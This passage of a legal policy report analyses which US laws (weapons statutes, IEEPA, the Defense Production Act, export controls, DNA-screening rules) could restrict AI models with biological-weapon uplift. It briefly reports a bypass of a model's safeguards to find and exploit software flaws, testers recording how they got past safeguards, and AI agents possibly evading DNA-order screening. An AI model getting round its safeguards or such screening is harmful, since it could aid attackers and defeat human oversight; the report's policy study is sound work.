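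*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* sets out the argument for applying biological weapons law to developers. Because a model that is useful for making biological weapons will help whoever wants to make them, releasing it could amount to "knowingly" assisting them, and the government could ask a court to forbid the release. The Justice Department could create something like a licensing system by suing whenever a developer planned to publish a dangerous model.

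The memorandum relies on the word "preparation" only when it discusses the parallel law on chemical weapons, but section 177 also contains it. This strengthens the argument somewhat, because a government lawyer could describe training a dangerous model, or readying it for download, as preparation to assist an attacker. The Biological Weapons Convention also requires its members to take "any necessary measures" against the spread of these weapons, which favours a broad reading of a law that Congress passed to carry out the treaty.

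The word "knowingly" is still an obstacle to this argument. The government can act earlier against preparation, but the preparation must be for something that section 175 forbids, and that section requires the helper to know it is assisting a state or organisation. Before a release, the government usually could not name such a state or organisation. It would also have to explain why the Act covers software development when Congress wrote that nothing in it was intended to "restrain or restrict peaceful scientific research or development".

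Another part of section 177 covers biological agents, toxins and delivery systems with "no apparent justification" for peaceful purposes. It doesn't require proof of a weapons purpose, and it leaves the owner to prove a peaceful one. It doesn't cover AI models, because they are not biological agents, toxins or delivery systems.

The memorandum found no precedent for using section 177 against a technology that a third party might misuse. Section 175 cases have usually involved people who possessed biological agents or were thought to possess them. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court read the chemical weapons law narrowly. A woman had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car, mailbox and door, and the Court refused to treat this local assault as chemical warfare without clearer language from Congress. A judge could be equally reluctant to read a biological weapons law as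 authority to control the AI industry.

In practice, the government would also have to learn of the danger before the release and persuade a judge within days, but no general federal law requires developers to hand over their test results. The government would have its best chance against a company that promoted its model for making weapons or was about to give it to a known terrorist group. An ordinary developer whose model had a worrying test result would probably win in court.

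### Instructions for a crime

Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the First Amendment allows the government to punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. So an essay praising germ warfare would normally be protected.

Courts have sometimes refused to protect speech that gives practical help with a crime. The Congressional Research Service describes decisions in which judges rejected free speech defences from people who taught a group to make bombs for an expected civil disorder or helped a particular person manufacture illegal drugs. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended murderers to use the book.

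The manager who keeps serving a known attacker would therefore have a weak First Amendment defence, because the company would be helping with a specific crime. It would matter little that the help consisted of words.

A general release is closer to publishing a textbook. The Supreme Court wrote in 2002 that the government may not ban speech for increasing the chance of a crime "at some indefinite future time", according to the Congressional Research Service. A test for biological uplift measures something close to that increased chance.

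A government lawyer would respond by citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld section 2339B against people who wanted to train two designated terrorist groups in resolving disputes peacefully. Mark and Scher emphasise that the government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. They argue that an open-weight release raises the same concern, because it would give dangerous groups a resource they lack. But the Court stressed that the law covered speech to, or in coordination with, groups the speaker knew to be terrorists. A developer that posts weights publicly is not coordinating with anyone, so the comparison is much weaker than they suggest.

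### Are model weights speech?

The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper. The government required a licence for this, so he sued. A federal district court and then a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that his source code (the text programmers write and read) was protected expression. The panel did not extend its ruling to object code, the version a machine runs. Its decision is not binding precedent, because the court withdrew it for a rehearing that never took place.

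Two other appeals courts reached mixed results. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly expressive but upheld an order against posting it online, reasoning that the order was aimed at what the program did.

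Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers read, discuss and teach the algorithms, but the weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn what another person thinks. Even specialists struggle to explain how those numbers produce an answer. On this view, weights resemble object code because they instruct a machine.

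The opposing argument is that a chatbot produces sentences for people to read, unlike a program that performs the mechanical task of unlocking a DVD. Restricting a model's weights because of what those sentences might contain therefore looks like an indirect way to restrict the sentences. The First Amendment also protects readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, even though the foreign government that sent it had no First Amendment right to assert.

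Courts have only begun to consider whether chatbot output is speech. In May 2025, a trial judge in Florida let claims against Character Technologies proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but she did allow the company to rely on its users' First Amendment rights. Other courts may differ. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people create with a model as the users' own speech, without giving the model any rights.

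A protein sequence predicted by a biological design tool seems less like speech than a chatbot's paragraph does. But university scientists often publish these tools alongside papers, as Bernstein wanted to do, and could argue that the weights are part of an academic exchange. They might have a stronger free-speech claim than a company selling access to a chatbot, even if their tool were more dangerous.

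The functional view of weights seems better, at least for an order that concerns what a model enables people to do. A judge could still avoid deciding whether weights are protected speech by assuming they have some protection and asking whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict them.

The answer would depend partly on how the government framed its rule. A law that targets speech on particular subjects must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test that few laws pass. Preventing a biological attack is plainly a compelling interest, but an order to block all discussion of virology would be far too broad. A rule that applies regardless of content faces an easier test, and courts have often upheld limits on software by describing them as content-neutral. Mark and Scher think safety testing might qualify as content-neutral, though they concede checks for weapons instructions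 will probably require officials to look at content.

### Orders against publication

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are restrictions on speech before it happens. A licensing system can survive if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and if the government must justify any refusal. An injunction against one publication faces a stricter test. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, Justice Potter Stewart voted against an injunction because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

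If weights are speech, an injunction under section 177 would have to meet something like that standard. Test results would rarely be enough, because they show that an attack is more likely, not that one will surely follow. The government would need stronger evidence, perhaps that a capable group was waiting for the model and had everything else it needed.

The closest case is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to print an article, based on unclassified sources, about how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin forbade publication, reasoning that nuclear war could destroy everything, including free speech. About six months later a newspaper published much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The decision shows that one judge was willing to block publication of dangerous technical information, but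 it does not bind other courts.

In that case, the government also had a law written for the purpose. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design, including information the government did not create, and lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop its disclosure. Congress has passed no equivalent for biology, so a judge asked to restrain an AI model would have to find that power in section 177.

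## Can economic, defence and export powers reach a model?

Economic and export powers can take an AI model offline. In June 2026, a single letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models for all customers worldwide. The officials who sent it were worried about hacking, not biology, and lawyers disputed whether the department had the authority to send it.

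Congress designed the economic, defence and export powers to control dealings with foreigners and to keep the armed forces supplied. Unlike much of health law, they can be used without an outbreak, but they are of little use against an American attacker or a model whose weights are already public.

### Foreign threats and foreign property

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the law behind most American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president can then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

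Suppose a foreign terrorist group is paying for an American chatbot and using it to plan a biological attack. The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to forbid the developer to serve the group, because the threat is foreign and the group has an interest in its subscription. The president would not have to prove, as a prosecutor would, that anyone at the company knew of the plan. If the customer is an American acting alone in Ohio, IEEPA does not apply.

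The president could also use IEEPA against a foreign developer, for example by forbidding American companies to host its models or pay for them. In August 2026 he issued an order of this kind for the electricity grid, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026). The order lets the energy secretary prohibit transactions with foreign entities that pose national security risks, according to *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* (Willrich, 2026).

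However, IEEPA does not allow the president to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs.

President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, failed partly because of this exemption. He used IEEPA in 2020, and two federal district judges blocked the restrictions because they would indirectly stop people from exchanging information. President Biden withdrew the order before an appeals court could rule. Congress later passed a separate law against the app, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025.

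A chatbot's explanation of how to grow a virus is information in the ordinary sense. The government could reply that the Treasury Department's sanctions rules have long limited the exemption for information to material that already exists at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot writes its answers on demand. That reply would not work for model weights, which exist in full before anyone downloads them, so the government would have to argue that weights are a working part of a machine rather than information, much as it would in a dispute over whether they are speech. The exemption has an exception for exports controlled to stop the spread of weapons, but it refers to sections of an older export law that Congress repealed in 2018.

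### The emergency over weapons of mass destruction

A president might not need to declare a new emergency to use IEEPA against biological misuse. On 14 November 1994, President Clinton declared one over the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in Executive Order 12938. President Trump extended it for a year in November 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2025), so it needed another renewal by 14 November 2026. Presidents have renewed it every year since 1994, so it is probably still in force. If it has lapsed, a president could quickly declare a new one.

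In 2005 President George W. Bush used the 1994 emergency to freeze the American assets of people and companies that help spread these weapons. The Treasury could apply the freeze to a foreign AI developer that had supported a weapons programme, and American companies would then have to stop dealing with it. A developer that merely releases a model to the public has not supported a weapons programme in any ordinary sense.

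A broader use of the 1994 emergency would be to make every American developer test its models for biological uplift. To justify this, the president would have to argue that foreign groups might use any of those models, and that the power to "regulate" transactions includes setting safety conditions for a whole industry.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) makes that argument harder to make. The government read the president's IEEPA power to regulate importation as allowing tariffs aimed at drug trafficking and trade deficits, as Arnold & Porter notes, but the Court rejected that reading. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs before 2025, and none has used it to license the domestic release of software.

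The ruling weakens traditional sanctions much less. IEEPA expressly lets the president "prohibit" transactions in foreign-owned property, so an order to stop serving a named foreign group would not depend on a broad reading of "regulate". The grid order, issued six months after the ruling, also consists of prohibitions.

### Making developers report

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to get industry to supply the Korean War. It applies to American companies whether or not a foreigner is involved, so it avoids IEEPA's main limitation. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

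In October 2023 President Biden used the Act in Executive Order 14110 to make developers of the most powerful AI models report to the Commerce Department on how they trained the models, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and what safety tests had found. The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so that it could include design tools. No other federal measure has come as close to a general duty to report biological test results.

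Commerce had begun requiring reports by 29 January 2024, according to official social media posts cited in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. That September, it proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule.

The legal basis was probably section 705 of the Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The penalties are modest, with a company officer who wilfully refuses facing at most a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

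Critics said the order stretched the Act too far. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argued that Congress wanted to ensure supplies of critical goods, and that section 705 only helps the president do that. On this view, collecting test results to guard against a speculative future danger has too little to do with production. Mehra objected on similar grounds to President Biden's use of the Act to plan for future pandemics.

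The Institute for Law & AI's memorandum calls the public arguments against the 2023 order "legally dubious" but acknowledges that the order was unusual. Commerce has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, and it last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. The order, by contrast, created a continuing duty in peacetime.

The order was revoked before anyone tested it in court. A one-time survey asking leading developers what their models can do in biology would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge, because it would resemble the department's earlier industry studies. The government could also argue that it needs the answers to decide which vaccines to stockpile, which would link the survey to production. A permanent reporting duty would be more vulnerable. In either case, section 705 would let the government collect information but not block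 a model's release, even after an alarming report.

### Priority contracts

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the president can make a company put government contracts ahead of its other work and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The government has used the Act to increase supply. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the priority power to obtain masks and ventilators. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that President Trump invoked the Act in October 2026 to increase oil production.

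The memorandum suggests that the government might use Title I to restrain AI developers by allocating scarce AI chips only to those that meet safety conditions, or by ordering the others to prioritise less dangerous work. It calls this use of the Act "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

The Act also makes it hard to control ordinary sales. To do so, the president must find that the material is "scarce and critical" and that the government can't meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the material's normal distribution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Computer chips might qualify, but a trained model would not, because anyone who holds the weights can copy them at almost no cost.

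The priority power could still be useful after an attack, when the government might need a developer's computers or staff to help identify a pathogen. Section 708 of the Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under an agreement the president has approved. AI companies could use it to share information about dangerous biological capabilities, or even to agree on a pause, but joining would be voluntary.

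A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would connect Title I to health emergency law. The president could use the priority power only during a national emergency, a disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency under section 319. A section 319 declaration could therefore satisfy one condition for giving orders to private companies, but those orders could cover only contracts and supplies. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April.

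### Is the Defense Production Act still in force?

As of 5 December 2026, the Defense Production Act is in force, but most of it will expire on 11 December unless Congress acts. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The annual defence bill then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, moved the date to 11 December. President Trump signed that law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

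Government funding expires on the same day. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step on 3 December towards a package that would combine another stopgap funding bill with the annual defence bill. Both kinds of bill have extended the Defense Production Act before. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the administration wanted funding to continue until the end of March, while some Democrats preferred February.

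A lapse would end the priority power and the section 705 power to demand information, but not section 708, which is permanent. An AI reporting duty based on the Act would therefore depend on Congress renewing the law every few months, or at best every few years.

### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department a more durable power that requires no declared emergency. Commerce keeps a list of more than 3,000 kinds of goods, software and technology that may need a licence before they leave the country. It can also require a licence for an unlisted item based on who will receive it or how they will use it. "Technology" here means information necessary to develop, produce or use something, such as instructions for growing a controlled virus.

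The Commerce Department's regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This is called a "deemed export". An engineer in San Francisco may therefore need a licence to show a controlled file to a Canadian colleague. The rule does not cover sharing with American citizens or permanent residents.

Commerce normally changes its controls by publishing a rule, but it can act much faster by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately. Before 2026, Commerce had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

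### The letter to Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on powerful new models. On 12 June Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

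Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) described the episode in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The reported concern was cyber capability. An American company, reportedly Amazon, had told officials that researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass method was narrow and revealed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

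Commerce relied on two legal grounds, neither about biology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers items at risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

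On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and to its foreign employees. Commerce withdrew the restriction on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. S&P Global (2026) described the result of about two and a half weeks of negotiations as a partial reversal.

### Is using a model an export?

Anthropic's customers use Fable and Mythos by sending questions to the company's computers and getting answers back, without receiving the models' weights. If providing this access is not an export, Commerce could have stopped Anthropic from sending the weights abroad or showing them to foreign staff, but not from serving ordinary foreign users.

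Commerce's past practice favours the users. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives neither source code nor controlled technology. Mayer Brown points out that the opinions were still on the department's website when it sent the letter. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology and would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that authority.

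A government lawyer would do better to focus on the model's answers. If a foreign user asks how to make something on the control list and the model provides unpublished technical details, the answer may be controlled technology. Rozenshtein thought this reading was arguable. It supports blocking particular kinds of answer, but would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's filters could not be trusted to block them.

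Mayer Brown found other weaknesses. Commerce should be able to name the item that a model is necessary to make or use if it treats the model as controlled technology, but the letter did not name one. The military intelligence rule also concerns particular countries, whereas the letter applied to foreigners from every country, including allies.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the letter, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Such a case is difficult to win because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual judicial review of agency action. A court can still consider whether an agency has gone beyond its statute, but the withdrawal may have left the judge with nothing to decide.

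The legal doubts made little practical difference in June. Anthropic complied within hours, because individuals who break export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. On 26 June another developer said it had limited the launch of its next models to trusted partners at the government's request.

### Questions from Congress

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick six days after the first letter. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) contains their 12 questions. They asked what evidence showed a risk of military intelligence use, whether other public models had the same capability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had given public notice and consulted other departments, as the law requires for controls on emerging technologies.

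Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, answered some of this at a House hearing in July. He said that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments. He also said that the government had based the decision on its own assessment of the risk, and that it "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. He named CAISI as the body responsible for such assessments. Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary system, he replied that developers now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

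An is-informed letter is attractive because it is fast and secret, but those qualities are also the main objection to it. The department could stop a dangerous biological model in an afternoon without publishing details that would help an attacker. But it could also single out a company it disliked, and outsiders could not check the evidence. That risk was hard to dismiss because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting.

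### A letter about biology

Commerce would have a stronger legal case if its concern were biological weapons. Shortly after the June letter, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* observed that Commerce regularly sends is-informed letters about exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The Anthropic letter turned out to have a different basis, but this one is available to Commerce. Section 744.4 of the regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will contribute to biological weapons anywhere in the world, so Commerce would not have to apply a rule about a few countries to everybody.

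Biology also makes it easier to identify a controlled item. If tests showed that a model gave reliable, unpublished instructions for producing Nipah virus, the Commerce Department could argue that the answers were technology for producing a listed pathogen. The dispute over whether remote use counts as an export would remain, but it would not arise if a developer planned to send a design tool's weights to a foreign laboratory.

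A different rule, section 744.6, avoids that dispute because it covers services. It forbids Americans to perform, without a licence, any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. The regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. An official could argue that a developer whose own tests show substantial uplift knows that its chatbot may assist the making of such weapons.

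This reading is too broad. As with the criminal laws, a court would probably require the developer to know of a particular weapons project. If general awareness of possible misuse were enough, the rule would also cover publishers of microbiology textbooks.

### Biological export controls and safety tests

Under existing export controls, exporters may need a licence for dangerous pathogens and toxins and for equipment that can grow microbes in large quantities. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the rules also apply to proprietary information about how to produce agents such as Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and ricin. A second set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, covers agents designed or modified for military use and related technical data. The State Department administers these rules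 and allows far fewer exceptions.

Commerce has also begun to control biological software and data. In 2021 it used its emerging technology powers to restrict software that is designed for DNA synthesis machines and can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. Such software resembles a biological design tool, but the control covers only software designed for those machines. In January 2025 Commerce restricted certain laboratory instruments, partly because the data they produce could help train biological AI models.

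Bloomfield and colleagues argue that export controls can make AI less safe. Testers check whether a model could help someone make a weapon by trying to get instructions from it. They then record its answers and how they got past its safeguards. Many of the best testers are foreign. If a Canadian in California reads a model's unpublished method for making ricin, the developer may have exported controlled technology to Canada. A licence can take a month or more, but developers want to finish testing within weeks. The developer can delay the model's release, use only American testers or risk breaking the law.

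Commerce lets companies share certain biological technology without a licence with nationals of Australia Group members. The group's 43 members coordinate controls on chemical and biological exports and include most American allies. The State Department's rules have no such exemption for biological agents, even for Britain, Canada and Australia, so discussing with their nationals how a model might help turn anthrax into a weapon could require permission.

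American testers face some uncertainty too. A tester who persuades a model to describe how to modify a pathogen might worry about the ban on services that "may assist or benefit" biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think honest safety work should not count as such a service, but say Commerce needs to confirm this.

Their article gives no count of tests that companies have delayed or abandoned. OpenAI complained to the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", which supports the argument, although a regulated company has an interest in making it. The article proposes only clear guidance, and licence exceptions for approved organisations that vet their staff, keep records and accept audits. This would cost the government little and remove an excuse for poor testing.

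Bloomfield and colleagues also see a benefit in export controls. If a public chatbot gives a foreign user controlled biological information, that may be an illegal export, and the developer could be responsible. This gives developers a reason to test for such answers and block them, provided they can test legally.

### Domestic users and published weights

The table shows how IEEPA and export controls apply to different ways of getting a model.

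| Situation | IEEPA | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign user puts questions to an American chatbot | Possibly, if the threat is foreign and the information exemption does not apply | Disputed, unless the answer contains controlled technology |
| An American company sends unpublished weights abroad | Possibly, subject to the same conditions | Yes, if Commerce has imposed a licence requirement |
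| An American puts questions to an American chatbot | No | Generally no |
| An American developer publishes its weights | Probably not | Generally no |
| An American downloads weights published abroad | Doubtful, because of the information exemption | No, since this is an import |

The omission of domestic users is serious. The FBI concluded that an American government scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and Americans carried out the Oklahoma City bombing. The June letter cut off American users only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreigners. A developer that checked its customers' passports could have kept serving every American, including any who were dangerous. The ban on services for biological weapons could apply inside the country, but only if the developer knew enough about the customer's plans to risk prosecution anyway.

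Published weights also fall outside export controls, because the regulations generally exclude technology and software that anyone may obtain and pass on freely. The Biden administration's rule on model weights, issued in January 2025 and never enforced, did not cover weights that developers had already published. A developer can therefore avoid the controls by publishing its model's weights, the form of release that spreads a dangerous capability most widely.

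Commerce could narrow this exclusion by regulation. It already does so for some encryption software and, since 2020, for files posted online that let a machine make the main part of a gun. A similar rule could require American developers to get a licence before publishing the weights of a model with dangerous biological capabilities. Developers would challenge it under the First Amendment. The rule also could not stop a foreign developer from publishing a model built without American technology.

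## Do the rules on risky research and DNA synthesis fill the gap?

These rules fill only part of the gap. In 2026 the White House issued two policies on the laboratory steps between a dangerous design and a living organism. They could make an attack harder whichever AI model the attacker used. But both policies work through conditions on federal research money, so a privately funded laboratory can fall outside them. Neither policy lets an official test, restrict or withdraw a model.

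Both policies come from Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. The order suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. It also gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 90 days to revise or replace the existing rules on DNA orders, but OSTP missed that deadline by 15 months. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether a replacement existed.

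### Why control DNA rather than models?

A digital genome sequence must be made into physical DNA or RNA before it can infect anyone, and laboratories often buy that material from companies that make it to order. A rule for those companies works whether the customer's design came from an American chatbot, a foreign open-weight tool or a textbook. It can also stop attackers who are in the United States or who use a model whose weights are already public, while export controls do little about either group.

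The biosecurity non-profit Sentinel Bio has made this case for years. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) call synthetic DNA and RNA "an outstanding biotech governance chokepoint". They want more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to be checking both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

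Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that DNA synthesis may not remain a chokepoint. Scientists have found new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces, so checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough. AI agents may also be able to get around many of the current checks. Monrad and colleagues think better software and checks on shorter pieces can address these problems for now, but they are prepared to give screening a lower priority if it stops working. Sentinel has begun a second programme on other physical steps, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

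### The July 2026 research policy

The first of the two policies, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), concerns what scientists do with the DNA. It sorts risky projects into four groups.

| Research | Can it have federal money? |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | No |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure it does not belong in the first group |
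| Research in a "country of concern", or outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern | No |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Only after the funding agency has assessed the threat and the institution |

Research on a biological agent counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment or escape detection, changing which hosts it can infect, and re-creating an extinct agent.

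The policy covers newly designed viruses too, because it uses the biological weapons law's definition of a biological agent rather than a list of organisms.

Researchers must state in writing whether a project falls into either of the first two groups. The independent body should complete a review within 90 days where practicable, and it can audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A scientist whose project unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that violates the rules can lose its current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Because grant agreements will make compliance a condition of payment, a false statement could also lead to a fraud case under the False Claims Act.

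Those are heavy penalties for a test that is hard to apply. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules. The test is even harder to apply to an AI-designed virus, because a researcher has to judge what the virus would do before anyone has made it. The test is whether experts would expect a harmful outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and experts may have little evidence for that judgement.

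The policy is also not fully in operation. Agencies have until 16 January 2027 to write it into their grants and contracts, and the suspension in the executive order continues until the new system is ready.

### Work that stays on a computer

The July policy applies when a researcher proposes to make or modify a dangerous organism, even if the design came from in silico research, meaning research done wholly by computer. But the policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research, including research meant to develop models or design new biological agents.

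Suppose a university group uses a federal grant to train a biological design tool on viral genomes, then uses the tool to design a more transmissible virus and publishes the model's weights. The policy prohibits none of these steps. But if the group asks for money to build the virus, the proposal will probably count as dangerous gain-of-function research, which the agency must refuse to fund.

The exemption is sensible in that computational work exposes nobody to a pathogen and vaccine researchers use the same methods. A ban on designing altered viruses might also stop scientists from predicting how a natural virus will evolve. But the exemption is justified only if the laboratory stage is the right place to intervene, which requires the policy to cover the person who builds the organism. Once the group has published its tool, someone with private money can use it.

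The policy counts an "information hazard" among the possible harms to society, but the harm must come from research "with a biological agent". An AI model isn't a biological agent, so an official couldn't use this provision to review the tool. The policy otherwise leaves AI to a group of officials that OSTP will convene to monitor how AI is used in biology.

The exemption doesn't apply when a foreign entity of concern is involved. An agency can't fund computational research in a country of concern, or research elsewhere abroad by an institution or individual of concern, even if nobody handles a pathogen. Officials had until 17 November 2026 to establish a list of these entities. This exception depends on who does the work and where, so it would bar funding for a harmless protein tool in a country of concern but not for a much riskier tool developed in Boston. It also covers only American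 grants, so a foreign developer with its own money can carry on.

### The November 2026 screening policy

The second policy deals with the supply of DNA. After scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, companies began working out how to prevent misuse, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). By the mid-2000s, gene synthesis companies had software for voluntarily screening orders and customers for signs of danger.

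OSTP first made screening a condition of federal funding in April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that anyone who took federal life sciences funding had to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. They initially checked sequences in stretches of 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) and could choose their own software, according to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University.

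On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main changes:

- Suppliers. People and organisations with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory) from certified "Adherent Suppliers".
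- Orders and customers. To be certified, a supplier must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines. A machine must refuse any job that a verified service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.
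- Reporting. The screening service reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports concerns it could not resolve.
- Penalties. As under the July policy, a violation can end an institution's funding and make it ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and will be in full force only in October 2027.

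NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and try to get test orders past suppliers and screening services. This is a substantial improvement over letting companies vouch for themselves. It matters particularly for AI because a design tool might alter a sequence enough to escape a check based on known pathogens while keeping its dangerous function. Nobody yet knows how well the verified services will detect such sequences.

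### Short pieces, old machines and an unfunded agency

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, relays several experts' doubts about the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes it but worries about the 50-nucleotide threshold. An attacker might split an order into many short pieces, buy them from different suppliers and assemble them. A lower threshold would catch more of these orders but produce more false alarms, and it would not solve the problem unless suppliers could also compare orders with one another.

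Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the benchtop rules apply only to new machines. Laboratories already own many older ones, which the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange. She also notes that scientists can modify existing DNA without making a sequence from scratch, so some routes to a dangerous pathogen don't involve a large DNA order. In her view, screening is necessary, but vaccines and hospital preparedness also need more money.

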